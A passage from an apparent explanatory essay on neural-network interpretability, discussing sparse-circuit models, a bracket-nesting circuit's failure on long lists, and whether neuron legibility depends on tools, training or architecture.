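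A second circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding tokens. This estimate is unreliable because the average also depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give 0.1, the same as one among 10. From this, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, a flaw that tests on short lists would have missed.

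The sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a model larger while holding the number of non-zero weights constant improved the trade-off between ability and small circuits, but the researchers could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also report early attempts to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary model, so that the sparse one could help explain it. The ordinary model would not have to be replaced, but researchers would again need to check whether the explanation matches it.

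The 16-fold difference is evidence against the strongest reading of "already clean", that ordinary training leaves circuits as simple as the task allows. If it did, forcing weights to zero shouldn't have made them so much smaller. The difference doesn't contradict the narrower claim that neurons in an ordinary model have clear functions, because the model could still connect far more of them than a task requires.

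### The network, its training or the tools

Researchers have changed their minds about networks that stayed the same, so legibility depends partly on the tools. The weights of InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron haven't changed, and if Cammarata is right about its V shape, a better method would have made it legible in 2020. Low scores from 2023 are therefore weak evidence that neurons can't be read.

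Tools can't explain all the differences, however. Kumar and colleagues used the same weight sweeps on both skull networks, and Gao and colleagues used the same search for circuits in sparse and ordinary models. In each comparison, what the tool found depended on how the network was made. Cammarata himself credits newer architectures with making the last layer of image classifiers readable. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that any trained network is legible to someone who looks carefully enough.

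The evidence for language models comes from a narrow range of systems. Qwen, Llama and Gemma are all transformers with gated neurons, trained on overlapping kinds of text. Similar results across them may show that this combination of architecture and data produces readable neurons, but not that others would.

Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the tools the same and varying the network. They would train models on the same text with and without gated neurons, with and without experts, and at several levels of weight sparsity, then give neurons from all of them to the same agents without revealing which model each came from. Including near-miss passages, such as ones about Utah for the Colorado neuron, would make the test harder for the descriptions to pass. If scores were high for all the trained networks but not for one with random weights, legibility would look like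 a general result of training on text. If scores varied mainly with the design, developers would have to consider that changing the design could make a network less legible.
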